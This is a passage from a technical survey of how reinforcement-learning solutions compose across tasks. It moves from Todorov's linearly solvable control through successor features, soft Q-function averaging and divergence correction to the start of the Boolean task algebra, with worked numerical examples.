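Todorov defines the desirability of a state as $z(x) = \exp(-v(x))$, which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since $v(x') = -\log z(x')$, the two terms in the bracket merge into $\log \frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}$. This looks like the inside of a KL divergence between $u$ and $pz$, except that the numbers $p(x'|x)z(x')$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $G(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)z(x')$, fixes that and leaves a correction term:

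$$v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x) + \min_u \mathrm{KL}\!\left(u\,\Big\|\,\frac{pz}{G}\right)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when its two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore zero, and the optimal policy is $u^*(x'|x) = p(x'|x)z(x')/G(x)$. In words, the agent follows the passive dynamics but tilts them towards desirable states. With the minimum gone, taking the exponential of both sides gives

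$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x)) \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\,z(x')$$

This equation is linear in $z$, so the agent can solve the task as a system of linear equations. At a terminal state, where the episode ends, the agent incurs a final cost $f(x)$, so $z(x) = \exp(-f(x))$ there.

### The composition law

Suppose an agent has solved several tasks that differ only in their final costs $f_k$, and has stored their desirability functions $z_k$. A new task has a final cost $f$ that satisfies

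$$\exp(-f(x)) = \sum_k w_k \exp(-f_k(x))$$

at every terminal state, for some weights $w_k$. Then the new task's desirability is $z(x) = \sum_k w_k z_k(x)$ in every state.

The formula holds at the terminal states by assumption. In the interior, every task's linear equation has the same $q$ and $p$, so multiplying each equation by $w_k$ and adding them shows that $\sum_k w_k z_k$ satisfies the equation too. The equation has only one solution for given terminal values, so this sum must be the solution. The map from terminal desirabilities to the full solution is therefore a homomorphism in the sense that it preserves weighted sums.

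Take a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The passive dynamics are an unbiased random walk, and $\exp(-q) = 0.8$ in every cell, so each step costs about 0.22 before steering. The linear equations are

$$z_1 = 0.4\,(z_L + z_2), \qquad z_2 = 0.4\,(z_1 + z_3), \qquad z_3 = 0.4\,(z_2 + z_R)$$

where $z_L$ and $z_R$ are the desirabilities of the exits. To seek the left exit, set $z_L = 1$ (no final cost) and $z_R = 0$ (an infinite final cost). The task of seeking the right exit is the mirror image.

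| Task | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit only | 0.494 | 0.235 | 0.094 |
| Right exit only | 0.094 | 0.235 | 0.494 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 0.588 | 0.471 | 0.588 |
| Either exit, solved directly | 0.588 | 0.471 | 0.588 |

Setting both exits to 1 checks the last row. By symmetry $z_1 = z_3$, so $z_2 = 0.8z_1$. Then $z_1 = 0.4 + 0.32z_1$, which gives $z_1 \approx 0.588$.

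The two stored solutions can also be combined for any other final costs at the exits. If the final cost is 0 at the left exit and 1 at the right exit, the weights are 1 and $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and the desirabilities are 0.529, 0.322 and 0.276. In general, one stored solution per terminal state is enough for all final costs.

### How the policies mix

Substituting the summed desirability into the formula for $u^*$ gives a rule for policies:

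$$u^*(x'|x) = \sum_k m_k(x)\,u_k^*(x'|x), \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{w_k z_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j z_j(x)}$$

The optimal policy for the new task is a mixture of the old policies, with mixing weights that depend on the state. In cell 1, the left-exit policy has a weight of 0.494/0.588 = 0.84 and the right-exit policy has a weight of 0.16. The left-exit policy steps left with probability 0.81 and the right-exit policy never does, so the mixture steps left with probability 0.84 × 0.81 = 0.68. Solving the "either exit" task directly gives the same probability. A fixed half-and-half mixture would step left only 40% of the time, even though the left exit is next to cell 1.

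Todorov's formula for the probability of a whole trajectory implies that an agent following the mixture behaves exactly as if it picked one of the old tasks at the start, with probabilities $m_k$, and then pursued that task to the end. From cell 1, it leaves through the left exit in 84% of runs and through the far exit in the rest. It doesn't always take the nearest exit, because the penalty for suppressing the random walk completely would be too large.

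### A soft OR

The composition law combines final costs by the formula $f = -\log\sum_k w_k e^{-f_k}$, which is a soft minimum. With weights of 1, costs of 1 and 3 combine to 0.87, slightly below the smaller of the two. A terminal state has a low final cost in the combined task if it has one in at least one of the original tasks, so the law expresses a soft OR.

The minimum is softer when steering is penalized more heavily. If a factor $\lambda$ multiplies the KL term, as in the work of Saxe and colleagues, the soft minimum becomes $-\lambda\log\sum_k w_k e^{-f_k/\lambda}$, which approaches the ordinary minimum as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Deep reinforcement learning later used soft value functions of the same kind.

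With weights of 1, this OR is commutative and associative but not idempotent. Combining a task with itself lowers every final cost by $\log 2$, which changes no decisions because each episode ends only once. But repeating a task inside a larger combination does change decisions. If the designer of the corridor asks for "left, or left, or right", the probability of stepping left from the middle cell rises from 0.5 to 0.61. Overlapping goals cause the same problem. For example, if exits 1 and 2 satisfy one task and exits 2 and 3 satisfy another, their terminal desirabilities are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The sum is (1, 2, 1), which favors exit 2 even though a logical OR would treat all three exits equally.

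The law does not yield the conjunction (AND) of these two tasks. The conjunction accepts only exit 2, so its terminal desirability is (0, 1, 0), which is not a weighted sum of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). An agent that has stored a separate solution for each exit can still compose the conjunction, because it can compute the new final cost at each exit and then choose the weights. The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues also relies on knowing the value of reaching each goal.

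The law also does not cover adding rewards. It requires a weighted sum of the exponentiated final costs, but adding two final costs multiplies their exponentials. The fork example from the first section, where optimal values fail to add, is therefore not a counterexample to Todorov's result.

### What the law requires

The derivation depends on several conditions, and each one supports a particular step.

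- The tasks must share their passive dynamics. Otherwise each $z_k$ satisfies an equation with a different $p$, and adding the equations doesn't produce the equation of any one task.
- They must share their interior costs, because the proof takes the factor $\exp(-q)$ outside the sum. Suppose the left-exit task keeps a factor of 0.8 but the right-exit task has 0.5. The sum of their desirabilities then solves a task with factors of about 0.78, 0.70 and 0.55 in the three cells, which nobody asked for.
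- They must have the same terminal states and differ only in the final costs there. If a state ends the episode in one task but not in another, the two tasks have different equations at that state.
- The price of steering must be a KL divergence, since this is what turns the minimum into a logarithm of a sum. If steering in the corridor were free, the agent would always walk straight to an exit, and the true desirabilities for "either exit" would be 0.8, 0.64 and 0.8. Adding the two single-exit solutions would give 1.31, 1.28 and 1.31.
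- The agent must be able to choose any distribution over the transitions that the passive dynamics allow. If a gust of wind can move a robot in ways its motors cannot counter, the policy $pz/G$ may be unavailable, and the minimum KL divergence is no longer zero.
- The costs must not be discounted. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the equation becomes $z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\,z(x')^\gamma$, and the power makes it nonlinear.

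Todorov considers the KL cost a sensible measure of effort and not particularly restrictive. In continuous time it reduces to the quadratic energy cost that control engineers commonly use. He sees the fifth condition as a more significant limitation, and *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) calls it the key restriction. Todorov also notes that the noise and the control cost are tied together, so steering a system with little noise incurs a high control cost.

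An ordinary MDP doesn't meet these conditions, but Todorov shows how to approximate one with a problem that does. He looks for passive dynamics and state costs under which each original action has its original cost. In a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, the resulting policy's cost was 0.9% above the optimum, compared with 64% above for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so this one test doesn't show how well the method works on other problems.

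### Todorov's demonstrations

Todorov first applied the law to a standard control problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Engineers can solve this problem by formula, and the resulting desirability functions are Gaussian. Weighted sums of Gaussians can approximate any shape, so the law extends exact solutions to final costs that are far from quadratic. In one example, seven quadratic tasks with evenly spaced targets combine into a task with a flat region of equally good end states. The composite controller pushes the system into this region and then does nothing, which saves energy.

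His second application was a model of a human arm with two joints, which he divided into about 20 million states. Solving one reaching task took less than two minutes of computing time. He then mixed the solutions for two distant targets. The composite controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand along the way. Todorov calls these results preliminary, and he did not expect to be able to divide a more realistic arm model into states this way.

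Storing one solution per terminal state is impractical when there are thousands of terminal states. Todorov therefore used singular value decomposition, which approximates a large matrix with a few components, to find a small set of components to combine. He tested it on a disk with 24,520 interior states and 4,163 boundary states, where the tasks were to leave at different points on the edge. With 40 or 70 components, the approximate desirability was close to the true one. However, the components can be negative, and near the boundary the approximate desirability was sometimes negative as well. The cost-to-go is undefined there because it is minus the logarithm of the desirability.

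Da Silva, Durand and Popović developed similar ideas at the same time for animated characters that walk, jump and dive. Todorov stresses that their component controllers were only approximately optimal, but the combinations still worked well. The exact law doesn't cover approximate components, so the finding is encouraging evidence that small errors in them need not ruin the result.

### Risk-sensitive control

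Todorov's agent minimizes its expected cost and ignores how much the cost varies from run to run. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) adds a parameter $\alpha$ for the agent's attitude to risk. A positive $\alpha$ penalizes variation in the total cost, a negative $\alpha$ favours it, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the original problem. To keep the equation linear, the paper replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergences, a broader family that includes it. In a simulation with two hills, a slightly risk-averse controller kept a moving mass on the lower, broader hill, where a small push was less likely to send it down. A slightly risk-seeking controller chose the taller, steeper hill.

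Their composition law combines final costs by

$$f = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_k w_k \exp\big((\alpha - 1)f_k\big)$$

When $\alpha = 0$, this is Todorov's soft minimum. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes an ordinary weighted sum if the weights add up to 1. When $\alpha$ is above 1, it is a soft maximum. A soft maximum of costs acts as a soft AND, because a terminal state has a low combined cost only if its cost is low in every task. For example, costs of 1 and 3 with weights of one half combine to 1.57 at $\alpha = 0$, 2 at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.43 at $\alpha = 2$.

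However, the designer cannot choose the operation and the attitude to risk separately, because $\alpha$ fixes both. Dvijotham and Todorov show that a risk-averse problem is equivalent to a game against an adversary who interferes with the transitions. The soft AND is available only when $\alpha > 1$, an extremely pessimistic setting in which the adversary dominates and the system drifts towards higher costs.

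When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, interior costs combine as well as final ones, because the optimal value function satisfies $v(x) = q(x) + \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)v(x')$ and so equals the expected cost of leaving the system alone. The exact law for sums is therefore the familiar one for fixed policies.

### Multitask hierarchies

A robot that has learned to reach each of ten rooms would ordinarily need 45 more policies to reach the nearer of any two. *Hierarchy Through Composition with Multitask LMDPs* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2017) uses Todorov's law to avoid learning these policies separately. The agent stores its solved tasks in two matrices, $Q$ and $Z$. Each column of $Q$ holds one task's exponentiated final rewards, and the matching column of $Z$ holds that task's desirabilities in the interior. Given a new task with exponentiated final rewards $q$, the agent looks for weights $w$ such that $q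 = Qw$ and acts on $Zw$. If no exact weights exist, it uses the closest fit and sets any negative weights to zero, which makes the solution approximate. In one demonstration, a simulated arm that had learned to reach single points could immediately reach for any point in a rectangle.

Saxe and colleagues then stack these libraries in layers. The designer places subtask states throughout the environment, and these become the states of a smaller problem in the layer above. When the agent enters a subtask state, the upper layer computes the optimal move in that smaller problem. It then gives each subtask state below a reward proportional to how much more likely that move makes it than the passive dynamics would. The lower layer treats these rewards as a new task and finds the right blend of stored solutions. Todorov's law guarantees an optimal blend for any rewards that the library can express,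 but it doesn't cover the rule for setting the rewards, which is a design choice.

The layers save work when there are many tasks, but not when there is only one. On a ring of $N$ states where the agent must learn to reach every state, each sweep of the algorithm carries information only about one state further, so a single task takes on the order of $N$ sweeps and all $N$ tasks take on the order of $N^2$. With layers of subtasks spaced $\log N$ states apart, the total falls to the order of $N\log N$.

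In the main experiment, a robot in an office building had to find the nearest charging station when only some rooms had one. It already had a policy for reaching each room. Saxe and colleagues compared their agent with one that used options, a standard method in which the agent picks one stored policy at a time and follows it until it reaches that policy's goal. Over 20 runs, their agent performed much better at first because it could express "room A or room B" as a blend, while the other agent had to learn which policy to choose in every state. The comparison favours their method because the task is an OR, the one operation the law handles well, and the competing agent was a simple implementation. The designer also had to place the subtasks by hand. Earle, Saxe and Rosman later proposed a way to discover subtasks from the set of tasks the agent will face, in *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery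 with Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2018).

*Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2020) extends the law to teams of drones. Each drone solves a joint problem with only its neighbours, which keeps the number of states manageable. To reach a new target, the team mixes its stored controllers, giving more weight to those whose targets are closer to the new one. Within each group of neighbours, the mixture is optimal for the soft minimum of the old final costs, but that soft minimum may not be lowest at the new target. If the old targets lie far apart on either side of the new one, the soft minimum is lowest near the old targets, so a controller that is optimal for it will miss the new target.

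## Adding and averaging rewards with learned value functions, 2017–2019

Todorov's law is exact, but it applies only to agents that directly control the transition probabilities, and it doesn't cover sums of rewards. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups looked for composition rules for ordinary MDPs, using value functions that neural networks learn from experience. Most of this work concerned weighted sums and averages of rewards. The optimal value function for a sum of rewards is not generally the sum of the individual optimal value functions, so each method either accepts some loss of optimality or learns something extra to correct for it.

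### Successor features

A fixed policy's values do add, and Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, build on this fact. They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, for example one feature per objective, and write the reward as a weighted sum, $r = \phi \cdot w$. All tasks share the same features, and each task has its own weights $w$. For any policy $\pi$,

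$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big]$$

The entries of $\psi^\pi$, called successor features, give the discounted amount of each feature that the policy will collect. They extend Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often a policy will visit each state. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so standard algorithms can learn them.

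Since $\psi^\pi$ doesn't depend on $w$, an agent that has stored it can evaluate the policy on a new task with a single dot product. Suppose a factory's production policy yields 3 units of one good and 1 unit of another, after discounting. At prices of 2 and 5, the policy is worth 11. If the prices change to 1 and 10, the agent can calculate the new value, 13, without running the factory again.

### Generalized policy improvement

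An agent with several stored policies can evaluate all of them on the new task and then combine them. Barreto and colleagues' rule, generalized policy improvement (GPI), picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy in every state. At each step, the agent picks an action that, if it then followed one of the stored policies, would do at least as well as following the best stored policy from the current state. Choosing again at the next step can only improve on that plan. The new policy can be better than all the old ones if different policies are best in different states. If the stored values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the new policy is worse than the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

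The new policy is at least as good as the stored policies, but it may not be optimal. Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The left exit gives a reward of (1, 0) on two objectives, and the right exit gives (0, 1). The agent can also go up to a landing, where it can take a third exit that gives (0.75, 0.75) or return to the junction. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent has stored the best policy for each objective. Neither policy uses the third exit, because returning from the landing to the preferred exit is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.75.

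When both objectives have a weight of one half, going up and taking the third exit is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the other two exits are worth 0.5 each. But under either stored policy, going up is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, because the policy would turn back at the landing. The GPI agent therefore leaves by the left or right exit and gets 0.5.

Barreto and colleagues also limit the loss relative to the optimal policy. With exact values, it is at most

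$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $w_j$ are the weights of the solved tasks. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved. The bound can be very loose, though. At the junction it allows a loss of 15, while the actual loss is 0.175. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features.

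The method transferred well in two experiments. In the first, an agent collected objects in four rooms over 250 tasks, and the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps. Barreto and colleagues report that the method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which got about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In the second, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved at reaching the other 8.

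### Rewarding randomness

A second line of work changes the agent's objective by paying it to act randomly. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how random the policy is in a state. It is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the price of predictability. The optimal values then obey a Bellman equation with a soft maximum:

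$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha\big)$$

Better actions are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the problem becomes a standard MDP.

Some researchers instead penalize the KL divergence from a reference policy, as Todorov penalizes steering. With a uniformly random reference, the two versions differ only by a constant at each step. The optimal policy is random, as with Todorov's coin, even if one action accomplishes nothing. *Will it Blend?* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that can press Right, which ends the episode, or Left, which does nothing. Each press earns a reward of −1. At a temperature of 1, the optimal agent presses Left 18% of the time.

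### Averaging soft Q-functions

Randomness is useful for composition because it preserves different ways to meet an objective. For example, if a robot must push a disk to a given horizontal position on a table, a deterministic policy pushes it to one arbitrary vertical position, whereas a random policy covers many, including the one that a second objective may require.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use this property to avoid training a separate policy for every combination of objectives. For two tasks with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, they approximate the solution for the average reward by the average of the two soft Q-functions:

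$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \tfrac12\big(Q_1^*(s,a) + Q_2^*(s,a)\big)$$

The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}$. If either old policy almost never takes an action, the new one will rarely take it unless every alternative is also very unlikely under at least one of the old policies.

The average overestimates the true value because it assumes that the agent can do as well as possible on both tasks at once. With $\alpha = 1$, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that

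$$Q_\Sigma \;\ge\; Q^* \;\ge\; Q_\Sigma - C^*, \qquad C^*(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[d(s') + \max_{a'}C^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where $d(s) = -\log\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}$ measures how far the two policies disagree in a state. It is zero if they are identical and infinite if they have no action in common. It equals half the Rényi divergence of order ½, another measure of the difference between two distributions. (Haarnoja and colleagues state the bound with the full divergence, which is valid but looser. Their proof establishes this version.) $C^*$ is itself an optimal value function, for an imaginary agent that earns disagreement as its reward.

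The fork from the first section, with rewards of (10, 0) and (0, 10), shows the effect. With $\alpha = 1$, each task has a soft value of 10.00 at the fork, so their average is 10.00. In the averaged task, both branches give a reward of 5, and the soft value is $5 + \log 2 = 5.69$. The difference of 4.31 is exactly $d$. Raising the temperature $\alpha$ to 10 shrinks the difference to 1.20, because the average of the soft values is 13.13 and the soft value of the averaged task is 11.93. But at that temperature, each original policy takes its best branch only 73% of the time.

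By a second theorem, an agent acting on $Q_\Sigma$ loses at most the discounted sum of $C^*$ over the states that the combined policy visits. Haarnoja and colleagues expect this bound to be quite loose. The bound provides no guarantee for deterministic policies, because their divergence is infinite wherever they choose different actions.

They tested the method in simulation by training an arm to push a cylinder to a line on a table. They then combined policies for vertical and horizontal lines so that the cylinder should stop where the lines cross. The combined policies left it 0.09 to 0.15 units from the target on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined task. Deterministic policies from another algorithm, DDPG, also combined well, with errors of 0.09 to 0.19, even though the theory offers no guarantee for them. A large divergence therefore doesn't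 always mean that composition will fail.

Haarnoja and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. They ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in the way:

| Policy | Successful stacks |
|---|---|
| Avoidance only | 0 of 10 |
| Stacking only | 3 of 10, with a collision every time |
| Averaged Q-functions | 10 of 10, with no collisions |

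The result is impressive, but it comes from only ten trials of one pair of skills. The skills were also easy to reconcile because the avoidance reward already encouraged the arm to move towards the target block.

### Exact disjunction

For OR, no such approximation is necessary in some environments. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact rule for deterministic environments. As in Todorov's work, the tasks must share their terminal states and differ only in the rewards there, and the rewards must be undiscounted. If the new task's terminal reward is a weighted soft maximum of the old ones, its optimal values are the same soft maximum of the old values:

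$$Q^*(s,a) = \tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp\big(Q_k^*(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature and the weights add up to 1. The proof follows Todorov's, because $\exp(Q/\tau)$ obeys a linear equation in a deterministic environment. But the agent doesn't need to know the passive dynamics in advance, and a neural network can learn the values.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the weights no longer affect the result. In a standard deterministic MDP, the agent can therefore solve "A or B" exactly with $\max(Q_A^*, Q_B^*)$. This OR is idempotent, commutative and associative. GPI also takes a maximum over Q-functions, but guarantees only an improvement over the stored policies.

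Van Niekerk and colleagues show with an example that the rule can fail when transitions are random. An agent has three actions and wants to reach either a purple state or a blue one, for a reward of 1:

| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two values | True value of "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

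Action c always succeeds, but the maximum ranks it last. The maximum counts only one of the two goals for each action, even though a random transition can lead to either.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the rule in a video game where the agent sees only pixels and collects squares and circles of three colours. After training separately on purple and blue objects, the agent took the shortest path to any purple or blue object without further learning. At a temperature of 1, changing the weights shifted how often it collected a beige square instead of a purple circle. They also observed informally that training directly on a task with several acceptable goals was difficult. The policy was extremely random at high temperatures and quickly settled on one goal at low temperatures.

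### Correcting the average

In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018), Hunt, Barreto and colleagues find that GPI is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent will follow one of its old policies from the next step on. They find averaging too optimistic, because it assumes that the agent can achieve the best result on both tasks.

At the junction with the landing, averaging does worse than GPI. With a temperature near zero, the averaged value of going up is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and that of the left or right exit is 0.5, so the agent goes up. On the landing, the averaged value of the third exit is 0.75 and that of going back is 0.9, so the agent returns to the junction. It then moves back and forth forever without collecting a reward, as in the attractors of Laroche and colleagues.

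Hunt and colleagues compute exactly how much the average overestimates. For the reward $b\,r_i + (1-b)\,r_j$, with $b$ between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$Q_b^* = b\,Q_i^* + (1-b)\,Q_j^* - C_b$$

$$C_b(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'|s')^{b}\,\pi_j(a'|s')^{1-b}\exp\big(-C_b(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big]$$

Haarnoja and colleagues' bound assumes that the agent always runs into the worst future disagreement, while the exact correction accounts for the agent's ability to avoid it. At the junction, $C_b$ is 0.135 for going up and 0.2925 for returning from the landing. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.675 and 0.6075, so the agent goes up and takes the third exit.

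The correction holds for random transitions and any rewards, but the agent has to learn it, which it can do from the experience it gathered while learning the original tasks. The agent needs a function that covers all values of $b$ for each pair of tasks, and learning becomes much harder with more than two tasks. Hunt and colleagues therefore also tried learning the correction only for equal weights and multiplying it by $4b(1-b)$ for other weights. This shortcut did almost as well in every test except a simple point mass, where it needed GPI's lower bound to constrain its estimates.

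They tested all the methods on "tricky" tasks like the junction, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two places and (0.75, 0.75) in a third. The agents were a point in a grid, a point mass, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". With the correction, the agents generally found the third place. Averaging did not produce a good policy on any of these tasks. GPI failed in the grid and usually missed the best target with the arm, but it succeeded with the ant. A network that took the weights as an input did well with the point mass and the arm but failed with the ant.

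Later work applied the same idea beyond averages. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with any function $f$ that combines rewards and uses $f(Q_1, Q_2, \dots)$ as a first guess at the combined value. The error in this guess is the optimal value function of another task, with the reward

$$\kappa(s,a,s') = f(r_1, r_2, \dots) + \gamma V_f(s') - f(Q_1, Q_2, \dots)$$

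where $V_f$ is the soft maximum of the guess. The reward $\kappa$ measures how badly the guess violates the Bellman equation at each step. If $f$ is an average, this yields Hunt and colleagues' correction. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* (2023) uses the same reasoning to find compositions for which the error is zero, when the tasks share their rewards outside the goal states. In general, though, finding the error means solving a new reinforcement learning problem, so the composition is no longer zero-shot.

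Adamczyk and colleagues use a similar auxiliary task to add the missing side to the one-sided bounds from the first section. For OR in a standard MDP, the combined optimal value lies between $\max_k Q_k^*$ and $\max_k Q_k^* + C$, where $C$ is at most the auxiliary task's largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. They tested the lower bound on a network learning the task "left side or bottom side" in a small grid. Penalizing the network for estimates below the bound removed the violations fastest. When they enforced the bound only during action selection, the agent scored well but its learned values remained wrong. Either of the old policies already solved this task, so a good score was little evidence that the combined values were accurate.

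### Why an average is not AND

Haarnoja and colleagues describe their method as combining objectives with a conjunction (AND), as in "move to the target and avoid the obstacle". But even a perfect solution to the averaged task may not satisfy both objectives. Nangue Tasse and colleagues make this distinction, describing Hunt and colleagues' method as exact for the average reward but only an approximation of AND.

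Suppose an agent must choose between two one-way corridors. One leads to a goal one step away that satisfies only task 1, and the other leads to a goal eight steps away that satisfies both tasks. Each task gives a reward of 1 at a goal that satisfies it and 0 at any other goal, and every step subtracts 0.1.

| Goal | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away, satisfies task 1 only | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
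| Eight steps away, satisfies both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximizes the average value goes to the near goal and fails task 2 completely, while one that maximizes the minimum value goes to the far goal. Divergence correction cannot help, because the agent has no choices left after it enters a corridor and the average is already the exact value for the averaged reward. The error comes from using the averaged reward to represent doing both tasks.

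Different weights would fix this case, but not if a third corridor leads in one step to a goal that satisfies only task 2. The far goal is then a compromise that the agent won't choose under any weights, like the one in the section on weighted sums. A large penalty for failing a task works better. If the reward for failing is −1 instead of 0, the near goal's average falls to −0.1 and the agent correctly chooses the far goal. But longer detours require larger penalties, so the designer has to know roughly how far away the goals might be.

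Averaging gives the same answer as AND when one outcome is best for both objectives. In Haarnoja and colleagues' pushing task, the point where the lines cross is ideal for both policies. Averaging and AND also agree in Hunt and colleagues' tricky tasks, because the place with rewards of (0.75, 0.75) has both the highest average and the highest minimum. These experiments show that the methods can optimize an average, but they don't test whether an average can replace AND. Van Niekerk and colleagues' game experiment suggests that it can't always. They averaged the values for "blue" and "square" to make the agent collect the blue square. This usually worked, but the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares, which satisfy only one of the two objectives.

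Taking the minimum of the optimal values instead of the average doesn't work in general either. At the fork from the first section, the minimum is 10, although neither branch serves both objectives. The two values come from different goals, and an ordinary value function doesn't record which goal its value comes from. The extended value functions of the Boolean task algebra store a separate value for each goal.

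## The Boolean task algebra, 2020

By 2019, researchers had an exact rule for OR in deterministic environments, but could only approximate AND and had not defined NOT for tasks. The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues covers all three. They first define the reward function of a combined task, such as "A and not B". They then change what the agent learns about each task, so that applying the same operations to the learned values gives the optimal solution of the combined task.

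### Tasks that differ only in their goals

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the construction with Four Rooms, a standard test environment in which an agent moves around a grid divided into four rooms. At each step, the agent moves one cell in any of four directions or stays where it is. The centre of each room is a goal, and the episode ends when the agent chooses to stay on one. The task "top" is to finish in either of the two top rooms, and "left" in either of the two left rooms. The agent receives a reward of 2 for finishing at a goal that belongs to the task, and −0.1 for every other step, including finishing at any other goal.

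The theory makes two assumptions. The first, which also underlies Van Niekerk and colleagues' rule for OR, is that the environment is deterministic and the tasks differ only in their rewards at the goals. A goal that ends the episode in one task therefore ends it in every task.

The second assumption allows only two rewards at the goals, a high one for the task's desired goals and a low one for the rest. In Four Rooms these rewards are 2 and −0.1.

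Rewards are undiscounted, and a policy that never reaches a goal has a value of minus infinity. This holds in Four Rooms because an agent that wanders forever accumulates step penalties without limit. An optimal agent therefore always ends at a goal, even if no goal is desirable in the task.

### The three operations

The definitions use two special tasks. The universal task $U$ asks for every goal, and the empty task $\varnothing$ asks for none. For any tasks $A$ and $B$,

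$$r_{A\lor B} = \max(r_A, r_B), \qquad r_{A\land B} = \min(r_A, r_B), \qquad r_{\lnot A} = (r_U + r_\varnothing) - r_A$$

OR takes the larger of the two tasks' rewards, and AND takes the smaller. NOT subtracts a task's reward from the sum of the highest and lowest rewards, which swaps the highest and lowest. In Four Rooms, a goal with a reward of 2 in task $A$ has a reward of (2 − 0.1) − 2 = −0.1 in "not A".

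All tasks have the same reward $r$ away from the goals, and the three operations leave it unchanged, since $\max(r,r) = \min(r,r) = r$ and $(r + r) - r = r$. A combined task therefore satisfies the same assumptions as its parts, so the designer can combine it again.

Earlier methods averaged the rewards instead of taking their minimum. In his master's thesis, *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse (2020) shows that the average can fail to represent AND after only two rounds of averaging. His four tasks are to reach the left, right, top and bottom of a grid. He averages their rewards in pairs and then averages the two results, after which all terminal states have about the same reward. This would happen if each reward fell steadily with distance from its wall, because moving toward one wall would raise that wall's reward by as much as it lowered the opposite wall's.

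### Which axioms need two-valued rewards

For any numbers, the minimum and maximum satisfy most of the laws in the first section's table, so only the identity and complement laws could depend on the second assumption.

The identity laws require only a highest and a lowest task, so they hold without the two-valued rewards that their proof in the 2020 paper cites. No task gives a higher reward at a goal than the universal task does, so the minimum of $r_U$ and $r_A$ is always $r_A$. Likewise, the maximum of $r_\varnothing$ and $r_A$ is always $r_A$.

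The complement laws require each goal's reward to be one of two values, for the same reason as with scores from 0 to 1. If a goal's reward in task A is 0.95, halfway between −0.1 and 2, its reward in the negated task is 1.9 − 0.95 = 0.95. Its reward in "A and not A" is then also 0.95 instead of −0.1.

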